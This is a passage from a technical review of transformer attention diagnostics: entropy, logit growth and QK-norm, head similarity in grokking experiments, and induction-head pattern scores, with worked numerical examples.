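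A researcher should therefore hope to see high entropy at the start. Rank collapse also doesn't always make a model unusable. In *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, Masumura and Taki (2025) found that many pairs of tokens had almost identical representations in the middle and last layers of an ordinary GPT-2 language model with 350 million parameters. The model still worked, though not as well as it could have. When the researchers gave each layer a running average of the attention scores from earlier layers, the tokens became more distinct and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 20.85 to 19.61.

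### Growing attention scores

Recent work on stability concentrates on the scores that enter softmax, often called attention logits. Scores have an advantage over entropy as a warning signal because they still show growth after attention has saturated, when entropy is close to its minimum of zero and barely changes. For example, scores of 20, 0 and 10 give nearly the same entropy as scores of 200, 0 and 100, even though the largest score is ten times higher.

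*QUEST* (2026) describes how growth in queries and keys can reinforce itself. The length of a query controls how sharply its position attends, and the length of a key controls how much attention its token attracts from all positions. If attending to a token helps reduce the loss, training can lengthen both its key and the queries that attend to it, and longer keys encourage still longer queries. Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Controlling changes to attention logits*, note that a large query amplifies any change in the keys, and vice versa. They therefore lower the learning rate of a head's query matrix as its key matrix grows, and the reverse. In language models with about a billion parameters, this kept training stable at a learning rate where clipping large scores did not.

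The most common remedy is query-key normalisation, or QK-norm, which rescales the queries and keys before the head multiplies them. With learned scaling factors, QK-norm may only postpone the growth. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), which describes a model that makes predictions from tables of data, reports that the factors kept growing in one layer while the training loss stayed almost constant. The gradients rose only later. The paper's solution was to remove the learned factors.

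Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One QK Channel, Many Sources*, provide the clearest evidence on cause and effect. They reproduced a known crash in GPT-2, in which rounding errors from a 16-bit number format build up inside the attention calculation. All six runs collapsed between steps 700 and 1,400. Storing the calculation's running totals in 32 bits prevented the collapse in both runs they followed for 4,900 steps.

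A further experiment introduced errors outside the query and key matrices by rounding the gradients of the MLP or value matrices to four bits. The spectral norm of the query matrix still grew uncontrollably, and all four runs collapsed. With QK-norm, none of four matching runs collapsed, even though the rounding continued. Saturated attention can therefore indicate that a run is in danger without showing where the fault is.

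Xie and colleagues also tested whether query-key growth causes the crash or only accompanies it. At every step, they removed the part of the update along the three strongest directions of the query and key matrices, then rescaled the rest to the original size. The query matrix's spectral norm stayed between 11 and 16, and none of the four runs collapsed in 15,900 steps. When they removed an equal amount from other directions, the norm climbed to between 237 and 491. Two of those runs collapsed, at steps 8,100 and 15,600, and the other two had not collapsed by the end. An internal measure can therefore become abnormal thousands of steps before the loss does, or in a run where the loss never fails during the observed period.

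Xie and colleagues used this lead time to build a controller that monitors the scores for saturation and switches on QK-norm when they first cross a threshold. It prevented the failure in every held-out run, while cutting the learning rate at the same moment did not. Developers of large models also act on the scores directly. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites the language model Kimi K2, whose training included a method for clipping excessive scores.

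### Transformers that estimate future reward

In reinforcement learning, low entropy is one reported reason why larger models do worse. In *TQL*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) trained transformers as value functions, which estimate how much reward will follow a given action in a given state. Each number describing the state or the action becomes a token. The training targets come partly from a delayed copy of the network's own estimates, which makes training prone to instability.

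When the network grew from 0.4 million to 26 million parameters, the average success rate on one group of five simulated tasks fell from 46% to 6%. Attention entropy also fell, as the larger networks concentrated their attention on a handful of tokens, and their value estimates changed erratically between similar actions.

Dong and colleagues then controlled entropy directly by adding a term to the loss that rewards high entropy in each layer. The term's coefficient grows while entropy is below a chosen target and shrinks while it is above. With the new design, performance improved by 43% from the smallest network to the largest, whereas earlier methods lost 10.6% on average. The design also included markers that distinguish state tokens from action tokens, so the whole gain can't be attributed to entropy. However, in a separate comparison at 26 million parameters, removing only the entropy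 term greatly reduced performance.

Constantly rewarding high entropy worked significantly worse than setting a target entropy, but better than leaving entropy uncontrolled. This suggests that these networks need to concentrate their attention somewhat. The best entropy lay between collapse and uniform attention, and Dong and colleagues had to choose it as a hyperparameter.

### When entropy falls because the network has learned something

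In the linear-map task of Baherwani and colleagues, attention entropy falls at the same time as the model succeeds at the task. A one-layer, eight-head transformer turns 16 random bits into 16 new ones. Each new bit is 1 if an odd number of the three input bits listed in its row of a fixed table are 1, and 0 otherwise.

Baherwani and colleagues examined one of the jumps in the overall loss. Between steps 2,500 and 3,000, the loss on a single output bit dropped abruptly to zero, and the entropy of two of the eight heads dropped together. The attention of these heads was roughly uniform at step 2,500, and by step 3,000 they had jointly learned one row of the table.

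The change can be small on the scale they used, a sum over all 16 new positions, even though it looks sharp on their plot. A head that attends evenly to only the 16 original bits has the maximum total of 44.4 nats, or 2.77 per position. When the head learns one row and divides its weight evenly among the three relevant bits, that position's entropy falls to log 3, or 1.10 nats, and the total falls by 1.67 nats, or 3.8%.

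The same change is a 60% fall in entropy at that position. Averaging over heads makes the change even harder to see. If only one of the eight heads changes, the mean falls by 0.21 nats out of 44.4, or about 0.5%. A researcher who records only the layer's average could easily miss the moment when the network learns a row.

Two heads can also divide the relevant bits between them. If one attends to a single relevant bit and the other splits its weight between the remaining two, their entropies fall by 2.77 and 2.08 nats. Both drops exceed 1.67 nats, although the network has learned the same row. The size of the drop therefore depends on how the heads divide the inputs, so it is a poor measure of how much the network has learned.

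The change in entropy also depends on where the head starts. An untrained head may attend to the new bits that are already visible as well as to the originals. If it spreads its weight evenly over all visible bits, its total entropy is about 34.1 nats, because the sum leaves out attention to the new bits. If it then learns to ignore the new bits and attend evenly to the originals, its total rises to 44.4 nats. This rise reflects useful progress, since every relevant bit is among the originals.

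How far entropy should fall also depends on how many inputs are relevant to the table, which Baherwani and colleagues varied from one to all 16. If a single head divides its attention evenly among them, its entropy at each position should end at 0 with one relevant input, 1.10 nats with three, 2.08 with eight and 2.77 with 16. When all 16 are relevant, the correct pattern is uniform, so a network that starts with uniform attention could learn the task perfectly without any fall in entropy.

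The experiment doesn't show that the fall in entropy came first. Both changes happened within the same 500 steps, and the detailed comparison covers one jump in one run. A head that settled on three wrong bits would have produced the same fall, so the evidence that this one reflects learning comes from the attention matrices, which Baherwani and colleagues could check against the table.

### When a head may have lost an operand

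In modular addition, a network that receives "a b =" must use both numbers. Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment of Nanda and colleagues, but varied where the network applied layer normalisation. This operation subtracts the mean from a vector, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. It changed how soon the network generalised:

| Vectors normalised | When the network generalised |
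|---|---|
| None | Late |
| MLP inputs | Earliest |
| MLP inputs and all attention inputs | Second among the main four variants |
| All attention inputs | Slightly earlier than with none |
| Value inputs only | Much earlier than with none, but later than with MLP inputs |
| Query and key inputs only | Not within 10,000 epochs |

Attention entropy was lower in the network that failed than in the network without normalisation. Singh and colleagues argue that the lower entropy and the failure are connected. The heads need information from both positions to form the products of sines and cosines, and attention that is too concentrated may leave out one of the numbers.

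A head at "=" that gives each operand half its weight has an entropy of log 2, or 0.693 nats. If the split is 0.99 to 0.01, the entropy is 0.056 nats, and the head passes on almost no information about one of the operands.

A fall in entropy can also be helpful at first and harmful later in the same run. An untrained head at "=" might attend evenly to all three tokens, with an entropy of 1.099 nats. If it stops attending to "=" itself, entropy falls to 0.693 nats, but the head loses no information the task requires. Nanda and colleagues found this lack of attention to "=" in their trained network. If entropy then continues to fall towards zero, the head may be attending too little to one operand.

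A head whose entropy falls close to zero may still be working properly. The heads that Nanda and colleagues analysed had entropy close to zero on some inputs, in a network that had generalised, because how they split attention between the operands varied with the input. If the mean entropy is low but the entropy of the averaged weights is not, the head is switching between operands. If both are low, it nearly always attends to the same one, but another head may supply the other operand. For example, two heads that attend only to *a* and two that attend only to *b* all have zero entropy, yet together they supply both numbers.

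The choice of rows to average also matters. Singh and colleagues report entropy averaged over rows, but the network has only one layer and gives its answer at "=", so the heads' outputs at other positions cannot affect that answer. The entropy of the "=" row alone would be a cleaner test of their explanation.

Their variant that normalises all attention inputs, including the queries and keys, generalised slightly earlier than the network with no normalisation, so normalising queries and keys does not prevent generalisation in every network. Normalising the value inputs may have compensated for it. Singh and colleagues found that a network without normalisation relies on the length of the MLP's input vectors when it memorises the training pairs, and normalising the values limits this shortcut. Since the speed of generalisation depends on this shortcut as well as on attention, the failed network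 doesn't show that low entropy caused the failure. That network may also have generalised after epoch 10,000, when the runs ended.

The result matters when choosing a remedy, because two operations with almost the same name can push entropy in opposite directions. QK-norm acts on the queries and keys, after the head has multiplied its inputs by the query and key matrices. If its scaling factors are fixed, it limits how large the scores can become. Singh and colleagues normalised the vectors before that multiplication, which still allows the matrices to grow. At a width of 128, layer normalisation initially gives every vector a length of about 11.3, so it would increase the scores wherever the original vectors were shorter.

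### What to know before reading the curve

An entropy curve needs a reference value, which comes from the task. If a single head gathers all the information an answer requires, and each required position counts equally, the reference is the log of the number of required positions.

| What the answer requires | Reference entropy (nats) | What a fall below the reference would mean for that head |
|---|---|---|
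| One particular earlier token | 0 | Impossible |
| Both numbers in an addition | 0.693 | It favours one number on that input |
| Three of 16 bits | 1.099 | It favours one or two of the three bits, or reads others |
| All 16 bits | 2.773 | It neglects some of the bits |

A fall in entropy towards the reference is consistent with learning, but a fall below it needs closer examination. The researcher then has to know whether the required positions change with the input, whether several heads share them, and which rows affect the answer, all of which can be known for a synthetic task. Averaging entropy over heads and positions hides most of this detail, so it is better to save each head's entropy at the positions where the network gives its answers.

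For a language model, nobody can supply the reference value, because the positions that matter differ from word to word and are mostly unknown. Researchers have to use other measurements instead. If entropy drops suddenly while the largest attention scores and the spectral norm of the query-key product rise sharply, training is probably unstable, even if the loss still looks normal. Learning is more plausible if the scores stay moderate while the loss on a particular skill falls. To confirm learning, researchers have to check which positions the head now attends to.

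## How alike the heads are: similarity and entropy spread

Entropy describes one head at a time, so it cannot show whether the heads in a layer are all doing the same thing. Verma's study of grokking tracked two numbers that compare heads with one another. Head similarity is the mean cosine similarity between the attention matrices of all pairs of heads in a layer, averaged over layers. For one layer with *n* heads,

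similarity = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ cos(Aᵢ, Aⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

To compare two attention matrices, the program flattens each one into a vector and computes their cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their norms. The result is 1 when the heads have identical attention, and it can't fall below 0 because attention weights are never negative.

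Entropy spread is the standard deviation of attention entropy across the heads of a layer, again averaged over layers:

spread = std(H₁, H₂, …, Hₙ)

where Hₖ is the mean attention entropy of head *k*. The 3% that these measures added to Verma's running time comes from matrices with nine entries. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of heads, and the number of entries with the square of the sequence length.

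### Two heads on three tokens

Head A in this example is the head computed earlier for "5 8 =", and head B is invented. Both have a causal mask.

| Reading position | Head A | Head B | Dot product of the rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.1, 0.9, 0 | 0.500 |
| = | 0.665, 0.090, 0.245 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.163 |

The dot products sum to 1.663. The squared weights sum to 2.010 for head A and 2.480 for head B, so the similarity is 1.663 / √(2.010 × 2.480), or 0.745. The mean entropies are 0.509 and 0.321 nats, and the spread is half the difference, 0.094. (Software that divides by *n* − 1 when it computes a standard deviation gives 0.132. With eight heads, the two conventions differ by only 7%.)

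The similarity of 0.745 seems fairly high, given that the two heads differ at "=", the only row that matters. In that row, head A attends mostly to "5" and head B mostly to "8", and the cosine similarity for that row alone is 0.28. Much of the gap between the two figures comes from the first row, which the causal mask fixes at 1, 0, 0 in every head.

The shared row also sets a minimum for the measure. It contributes 1 to the dot product, and the squared weights of a three-row matrix sum to at most 3, so the cosine of two heads can't be lower than 1/3. For *T* tokens the minimum is 1/*T*. The mean cosine for a layer of eight heads can't get that low, because the second position can attend to only two positions and the third to only three, so some heads must overlap. With three tokens, the lowest possible mean is about 0.56. Without a mask, the cosine of two heads can be 0, and the mean for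 eight heads can be as low as about a quarter.

Verma's formulas apply with or without a mask, but a mask changes the range of possible values, and so how to interpret them. A similarity of 0.88, about the lowest in the run described below, is 27% of the way from 1 to the lowest possible value with a mask, and 16% without one. On three tokens, a mask also lowers the maximum entropy spread from 0.55 to 0.30 nats.

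Similarity and entropy spread can disagree. If one head attends only to "5" and another only to "8", both have zero entropy at "=", so they add nothing to the spread but lower the similarity. A spread above zero proves that the heads differ, but they can also differ when the spread is zero.

### Three outcomes, set by weight decay

Verma's standard network learns addition modulo 97. It has four layers of eight heads, a width of 128 (16 dimensions per head) and 0.82 million parameters. The main experiment had 210 runs across 13 weight decay settings, with 10 to 30 seeds per setting.

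Almost no runs got past memorisation at low weight decay, while about 90 to 100% generalised at values between 0.1 and 2. The collapse at a weight decay of 10 left all heads with identical attention, so their similarity was exactly 1.

To explain how one setting can produce three outcomes, Verma treats training as a choice between candidate solutions. Each has a loss and a complexity, and the favored solution is the one with the lowest value of loss + weight decay × complexity. The numbers below are invented, except 4.57, which is the loss of a network that guesses evenly among 97 answers.

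| Solution | Loss | Complexity | Total at 0.01 | Total at 0.1 | Total at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise | 0 | 10 | **0.10** | 1.00 | 20.00 |
| Generalise | 0.1 | 5 | 0.15 | **0.60** | 10.10 |
| Collapse | 4.57 | 0 | 4.57 | 4.57 | **4.57** |

The argument shows that three regimes are possible but does not give the boundaries between them. To estimate the lower boundary, Verma fitted a logistic curve to the share of runs that generalised. The curve crosses one half at a weight decay of 0.0158 (95% confidence interval 0.0109 to 0.0200).

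This boundary is a midpoint, and some networks generalise at weight decays far below it. In a further 280 runs on four modular operations and two model sizes, 7 of 40 networks generalised at a weight decay of 0.003, and all 40 did at 0.07. Subtraction was the hardest operation: 49% of runs generalised, compared with 70 to 73% for the others. The fitted boundary for the small network was 0.0077 in this set, half the headline value, and the two confidence intervals don't overlap. Verma attributes the gap to the different mix of tasks and settings. Networks without attention heads also have a boundary, but at different values.

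The boundary also depends on when the researcher stops training. Verma's own rough derivation makes this plain. It assumes that weight decay shrinks the excess size of a memorising network exponentially, and asks which setting would remove 99% of the excess within 20,000 epochs:

4.605 / (0.001 × 18.6 × 20,000) = 0.0124

Here 4.605 is the natural logarithm of 100, 0.001 is the learning rate, and 18.6 is a correction factor fitted to one run. The result falls inside the confidence interval. However, a target of 95% would have given 0.0081, which falls outside it, and only three of five seeds gave a correction factor that worked. Training length is in the denominator, so by this formula doubling it would halve the boundary. This is consistent with the run in which Power and colleagues saw a network generalise without weight decay after far more steps.

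Verma also fitted a power law to the delay before generalisation, with the delay proportional to (weight decay − 0.0158) to the power −0.757. The formula predicts an elevenfold speed-up when weight decay rises from 0.1 to 2, and the measured speed-up was thirteenfold. The exponent matches neither of the two reference values from physics that Verma compared it with, and Verma doesn't claim that grokking is a physical phase transition.

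### The heads converge, then separate

In one run at a weight decay of 1, similarity between heads rose from 0.93 to 0.995 around the time the network generalised, then fell to 0.88 while test accuracy held. These values correspond to angles of about 22, 6 and 28 degrees between attention matrices.

The starting value is high because untrained heads all spread their attention fairly evenly. It therefore has little room to rise, and any rise would be hard to see on a plot with an axis from 0 to 1.

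Verma's run records on Hugging Face include 50 runs with these settings. Median similarity rose between epochs 100 and 200, when the networks also generalised, so the rise gives little or no advance warning at this weight decay. The heads separated later, between epochs 1,000 and 3,000. The runs also drifted apart from one another on both measures in that period, so the size of the separation varied a good deal with the seed.

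Verma calls the first phase "synchronisation", by loose analogy with oscillators that fall into step, and tested the analogy by fitting the curve that a simple model of such oscillators predicts. The curve fit poorly, though this does not cast doubt on the rise in similarity itself. In 16 of the 50 runs, the fitted curve flattened into a constant, so its parameters were meaningless. Among the other 34, the median fit explained 63% of the variance, and only four fits explained more than 90%.

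The vectors that heads write into the residual stream provide better support. At saved checkpoints of three runs, Verma grouped the 32 heads by the direction of their output vectors and counted the groups. The runs had 11, 15 and 8 groups at the first checkpoint. One run fell to 4 groups at epoch 160 and later reached 24, and another stayed between 9 and 12 before rising to 20. The third was noisy and showed no clear dip. In two runs, the outputs became more varied after generalisation, as the attention matrices did. However, three runs is a small sample, and the counts depend on the similarity threshold used for grouping.

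This second phase happens after the network has reached high test accuracy. The heads may be refining the solution, or they may be drifting apart because several arrangements give the same loss. Head similarity can't distinguish these possibilities.

### Some runs lose what they learned

When Verma extended one run to 20,000 epochs, the heads converged and separated a second time. Entropy spread peaked at 0.201 near epoch 10,500, or about 0.10 after smoothing. Then similarity climbed back to 0.99 and test accuracy fell to 46%.

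Prakash and Martin (2026) had described a similar loss in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* and named it anti-grokking. They trained a plain network on handwritten digits and a transformer on modular addition far beyond the usual stopping point. Test accuracy collapsed in both while training accuracy stayed perfect. They look for abnormally large eigenvalues in shuffled weight matrices, a method that needs no attention weights.

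The collapse is far from inevitable. Verma ran five seeds at each of four weight decays for the full 20,000 epochs:

| Weight decay | Seeds that kept their accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.5 | 4 of 5 |
| 1.0 | 3 of 5 |
| 2.0 | 4 of 5 |

Verma interprets this as a tendency for collapse to occur more often at higher weight decay, but two failures are too few to support that. If weight decay made no difference, two failures among ten seeds would both occur in the same group of five 44% of the time. In Prakash and Martin's digit network, by contrast, adding weight decay reduced the loss of accuracy, though collapse in that network may have a different cause.

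### How much of the spread is specific to learning

Heads can differ in entropy without having learned anything general. Verma trained 15 networks on randomly assigned answers, which a network can memorise but never generalise from. The networks' entropy spread still peaked at 0.087 on average (standard deviation 0.025).

Networks learning real addition had peaks 1.11 standard deviations higher than networks trained on random labels. This difference is large by the usual conventions but small for a diagnostic. If the peaks are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen addition run would have a higher peak than a randomly chosen random-label run only about 78% of the time. A peak near 0.1 is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the smoothed peak of 0.10 in the long run above is hardly distinguishable from what random labels produce.

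Peak spread also depends on the network's shape. Verma kept the total width fixed and changed the number of heads, so more heads meant fewer dimensions for each. Across 44 runs, peak spread rose with the dimension per head and then levelled off. At about two dimensions per head, it was only as high as with random labels.

A plausible reason is that a head's table of scores is the product of its queries and keys, so its rank can't exceed the dimension of those vectors, and a head with two dimensions can produce few patterns. But Verma didn't establish what rank modular addition requires. At a width of 128, two dimensions per head also means 64 heads instead of eight, so the experiment can't separate the effect of smaller heads from that of more heads. Peak values from networks with different numbers of heads therefore aren't directly comparable.

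### In how many ways the heads differ

A mean similarity of 0.88 could come from one odd head among seven identical ones, or from eight heads that each differ a little. Verma used a further measure, the participation ratio of the head covariance, to describe how the variation is distributed. The covariance matrix records how the heads' patterns vary together, and each of its eigenvalues gives the amount of variation along one independent direction. With eigenvalues a₁ to aₙ,

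R = (Σ aₖ)² / Σ aₖ²

R is the order-2 effective number from the section on entropy, applied to eigenvalues instead of attention weights. Eight equal eigenvalues give R = 8, and a single non-zero one gives R = 1. Eigenvalues of 4, 2, 1 and 1, with four zeros, give R = 64 / 22, or about 2.9 effective directions. Verma rescales R to (R − 1) / (n − 1), which runs from 0 to 1.

In the long run that ended in collapse, the average over the four layers went as follows.

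| Epoch | Stage, in Verma's account | Rescaled ratio | Effective directions, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Start | 0.864 | 7.0 |
| 500 | Heads converge | 0.612 | 5.3 |
| 2,500 | Heads separate | 0.548 | 4.8 |
| 7,500 | Heads converge again | 0.293 | 3.1 |
| 12,500 | Heads separate again | 0.276 | 2.9 |
| 15,000 | Collapse | 0.399 | 3.8 |
| 20,000 | Collapse | 0.251 | 2.8 |

The ratio fell while the heads were converging and was even lower after they had separated, so it measures something other than similarity. Probably the early differences between heads are random and point in all directions, while the later ones lie along a few directions learned in training. Four other seeds showed the same general pattern.

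The ratio is less convincing as a warning of collapse. It was almost as low at epoch 12,500, before the collapse stage, as at epoch 20,000, and it rose in between. Verma's plot shows a clearer final drop, to 0.13, because it uses the median of the layers instead of the mean. The signal depends on that choice, so it needs to be confirmed in more runs.

### Identical heads in working and broken networks

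Head similarity is hard to interpret mainly because values close to 1 appear in networks in very different conditions. Verma's largest model, with 85 million parameters, reached a similarity of 1.000 and an entropy spread of 0.000 by epoch 3,000 at a weight decay of 1, the setting at which the small network reliably generalised. By contrast, *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a network whose heads were identical from the start and which worked perfectly.

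| Network | Head similarity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Verma's small network around grokking | 0.995 | Generalises |
| The same network late in one long run | About 0.99 | Test accuracy falls to 46% |
| The same network at weight decay 10 | 1.000 | Never generalises |
| Verma's 85-million-parameter network | 1.000 | Never generalises |
| Yildirim's network with fixed attention | 1 by construction | 100% test accuracy in all ten seeds |

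Yildirim set every attention score to zero before softmax, so each head always weighted the three tokens equally. The network had four heads and learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the pairs. With ordinary learned attention and layer normalisation, it took 54,160 epochs on average to generalise at the lower of two learning rates and 7,800 at the higher. With fixed attention, training and test accuracy rose together, without a grokking delay.

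Uniform attention is enough here because *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a*. The network doesn't need to route the two numbers differently, and the MLP can work out the answer from their sum. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, examined how a one-layer transformer with constant attention does this for addition modulo 59. The network places the numbers on a circle, like the network Nanda and colleagues studied, but takes the midpoint of the two numbers instead of multiplying sines and cosines. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so finding the line gives the answer. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the centre, and the network compensates by using several circles with different spacings. Its accuracy was 32.8% when only one circle was kept and 91.4% when three were kept.

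A standard network with learned attention used the multiplication method on the same task. The heads' attention patterns are therefore linked to what the network computes, but identical patterns don't mean the network computes nothing.

A little algebra shows exactly what a layer loses when its heads agree. Let xⱼ be the vector at position *j* and Mₖ the product of head *k*'s value and output matrices. If all heads have the same attention weights, the output at position *i* is

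Σₖ Mₖ · (Σⱼ a(i, j) xⱼ)

When all heads have the same attention pattern, the layer takes one weighted average of its inputs and applies one combined matrix to it, so it acts as a single head with a larger value matrix. It can still pass on as much information about that average as before, but it can no longer send different averages to different parts of the residual stream, which is the reason for having several heads.

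In the network at weight decay 10, the optimiser shrinks every parameter by 1% per step. This probably drives the query and key matrices towards zero, which makes attention uniform in every head. Verma shows mathematically that extreme weight decay forces a network towards its simplest solution, but the claim that this leads to identical attention is based on observation.

*Flag Varieties* (2026) suggests a subtler way for weight decay to make heads alike. If the sum of two heads' query matrices is fixed, the penalty on their squared entries is smallest when the matrices are equal. For two numbers that sum to 4, for example, the penalty is 9 + 1 = 10 for 3 and 1, but 8 for 2 and 2. This is the paper's toy model, which leaves out keys, values and softmax. The omission matters because nothing in a real layer keeps the sum fixed. Reversing the signs of one head's query and key matrices changes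 the sum but not the head's attention weights.

Recording mean attention entropy alongside similarity helps to distinguish some of these cases. Similarity is 1 and entropy spread is 0 both when all heads attend uniformly and when they all attend only to the same token, but mean entropy is at its maximum in the first case and zero in the second. A researcher would still need test accuracy to distinguish the dead network from Yildirim's working one, because attention is uniform in both.

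Verma says that the two measures, head similarity and entropy spread, reflect redundancy among heads and not the function of any one head. In one intervention consistent with this, re-initialising two of the eight heads reduced the later peak in entropy spread, but every network still generalised.

### Three tokens are very few

Because the sequences in these experiments have only three tokens, two heads can disagree strongly and still have high similarity. For example, two heads with a causal mask might both split their attention evenly in the second row, while at "=" one gives 0.7 of its weight to *a* and 0.3 to *b*, and the other does the reverse. Their similarity is 1.92 / 2.08, or 0.92, although they have opposite preferences in the row that produces the answer. Comparing only the "=" rows gives 0.72. Rows at other positions can still matter in a four-layer network, since later layers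 may use them, but the comparison should leave out the first row if the network has a mask.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, used the same cosine similarity on language models with 2 to 12 layers, mainly to test whether two training runs produce the same heads. They trained up to 50 copies of each model with different seeds and matched every head with the most similar one in the same layer of another copy. The matched heads became much less similar as the prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. The paper attributes this to more varied interactions between tokens. The causal mask may also explain part of the drop, because it makes the first row of the attention matrix identical in every head, and that row is a smaller share of the matrix when the prompt is longer.

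Weight decay made heads more reproducible across seeds in the deeper models and barely changed how well the models predicted text. This result is about heads in different networks, so it doesn't show that heads within a layer became more alike.

Bali and colleagues also compared the heads within each layer, which is closer to what Verma measured. Heads were most alike in the early and late layers and most distinct in the middle ones. Match quality across seeds followed the same pattern. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, it was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Both of Verma's measures average over layers, which would blur these differences and could hide a change confined to the middle of a deep model.

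## Scores for known attention patterns

A pattern score measures how much of a head's attention falls on positions that a researcher specified in advance. This shows where the head attends, which entropy and head similarity do not. In a synthetic task, the specified positions are those that determine the answer. In language models, researchers look for a few simple patterns that recur across models.

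### Three common scores

The previous-token score is the weight a(i, i − 1) that each position i gives to the one before it, averaged over positions. The first-token score is the same average for a(i, 1), the weight each position gives to the first.

The prefix-matching score measures whether a head can find its place in a repeated sequence. The test sequence consists of random tokens, so knowledge of language doesn't help to predict it. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, use *s* random tokens followed by the first *s* − 1 of them again:

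prefix matching = 1/(s − 1) · Σ a(s + i, i + 1), summed over i from 1 to s − 1

The score uses the attention weight from each repeated token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. For example, in the sequence "7 2 9 4 7 2 9", the second "7" should attend to the first "2". The table gives these weights for an invented head at the three repeated tokens.

| Reading position | Weight on the first token | Weight on the previous token | Weight on the token after the earlier match |
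|---|---|---|---|
| Second 7 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Second 2 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Second 9 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.70 |

The prefix-matching score is 0.70. A head with uniform attention would average 0.17 in every column, because the three positions can attend to five, six and seven tokens. With 50 random tokens instead of four, uniform attention would score 0.014, so low scores from sequences of different lengths aren't comparable.

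Olsson and colleagues require an induction head to copy as well as match prefixes. A head copies if its output raises the probability of the token it attends to, and they score this separately on a scale from −1 to 1. One head in their largest model scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. On a sentence given in English, French and German, it attended to the word that came next in the earlier translation.

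### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer. In "7 2 9 4 7", they predict "2" as follows:

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head at "2" attends to the "7" before it and copies that token's identity into the residual stream at "2".
2. In the later layer, the induction head at the second "7" forms a query from its own token.
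3. The key at "2" now contains the information that a "7" came before it, so it matches the query best, and the head attends there.
4. The induction head's value and output matrices copy the identity of "2" to the second "7", which makes "2" the more likely prediction.

This circuit needs two layers, because in the first layer the key at "2" can depend only on that token and its position. The circuit works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

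Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a test of this account in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. In two-layer networks without MLPs, Redwood replaced each head's attention with an idealised version. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss difference that the previous-token head made. For the induction head, a simple matching rule recovered only about 65%. Allowing the rule to also match two preceding tokens recovered another 10%.

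### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 language models, with 1 to 40 layers and up to 13 billion parameters, to find out whether induction heads explain in-context learning. They defined in-context learning broadly as better prediction later in a text. Their in-context learning score is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, so a more negative score means the model benefits more from the extra context.

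In models with more than one layer, the drop in loss from token position 50 to position 500 grew abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. At 0.4 nats, the correct token gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, by geometric mean. The change came between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, or 1 and 3 billion in the small models. Prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump where the loss briefly fell faster. Olsson and colleagues call this a phase change. The one-layer model had no induction heads and no phase change.

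Predictions for single words changed as the account would suggest. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

The timing alone doesn't prove that induction heads caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models might learn to combine heads across layers in general during this window, which would produce both induction heads and other useful mechanisms. The timing evidence is also weaker for the larger models, which had only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, compared with 200 for the small ones.

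### Changing the architecture and removing heads

To go beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues made induction heads easier to form. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at position *j* with the key before it:

kⱼ ← σ(α) · kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) · kⱼ₋₁

Here α is a number the head learns, and σ maps it to the range 0 to 1. The mixed key contains information about the previous token, so a single layer can do what the two-head circuit does. One-layer models with smeared keys went through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual.

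According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the smeared-key experiment matters because it changes how the circuit forms, whereas removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model needs that head at that checkpoint. But smeared keys give every head access to the previous token, so they could also speed up other mechanisms that need that access.

Olsson and colleagues also removed heads one at a time from the small models, more than 50,000 times across checkpoints. They first ran the model normally and saved every attention pattern. Then they ran it again with one head's output set to zero and the saved patterns held fixed, so the removal could not change where later heads attended. In models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads.

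The result is harder to interpret in models with MLPs. An MLP may rely on the output of two heads but work reasonably well with one, so removing either head alone can understate its importance. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from the large models because doing so would have taken too much computation. They rate their evidence as follows.

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
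|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) later measured prefix matching in eight small open models with MLPs. The best head in each model scored between 0.87 and 0.98. Removing that head clearly reduced copying in some models but had a weak or insignificant effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP from the same layer did at least as much damage as removing the head. A score near 1 therefore shows what a head attends to, but not how much the model depends on it.

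### Copying and other in-context learning

The in-context learning score also has a weakness, which Şahin and colleagues exposed by training billion-parameter models in two ways. The ordinary model learned from every token, while the other, trained with a method called HAPAX, got no training signal from the 31.7% of tokens that an induction head could have predicted.

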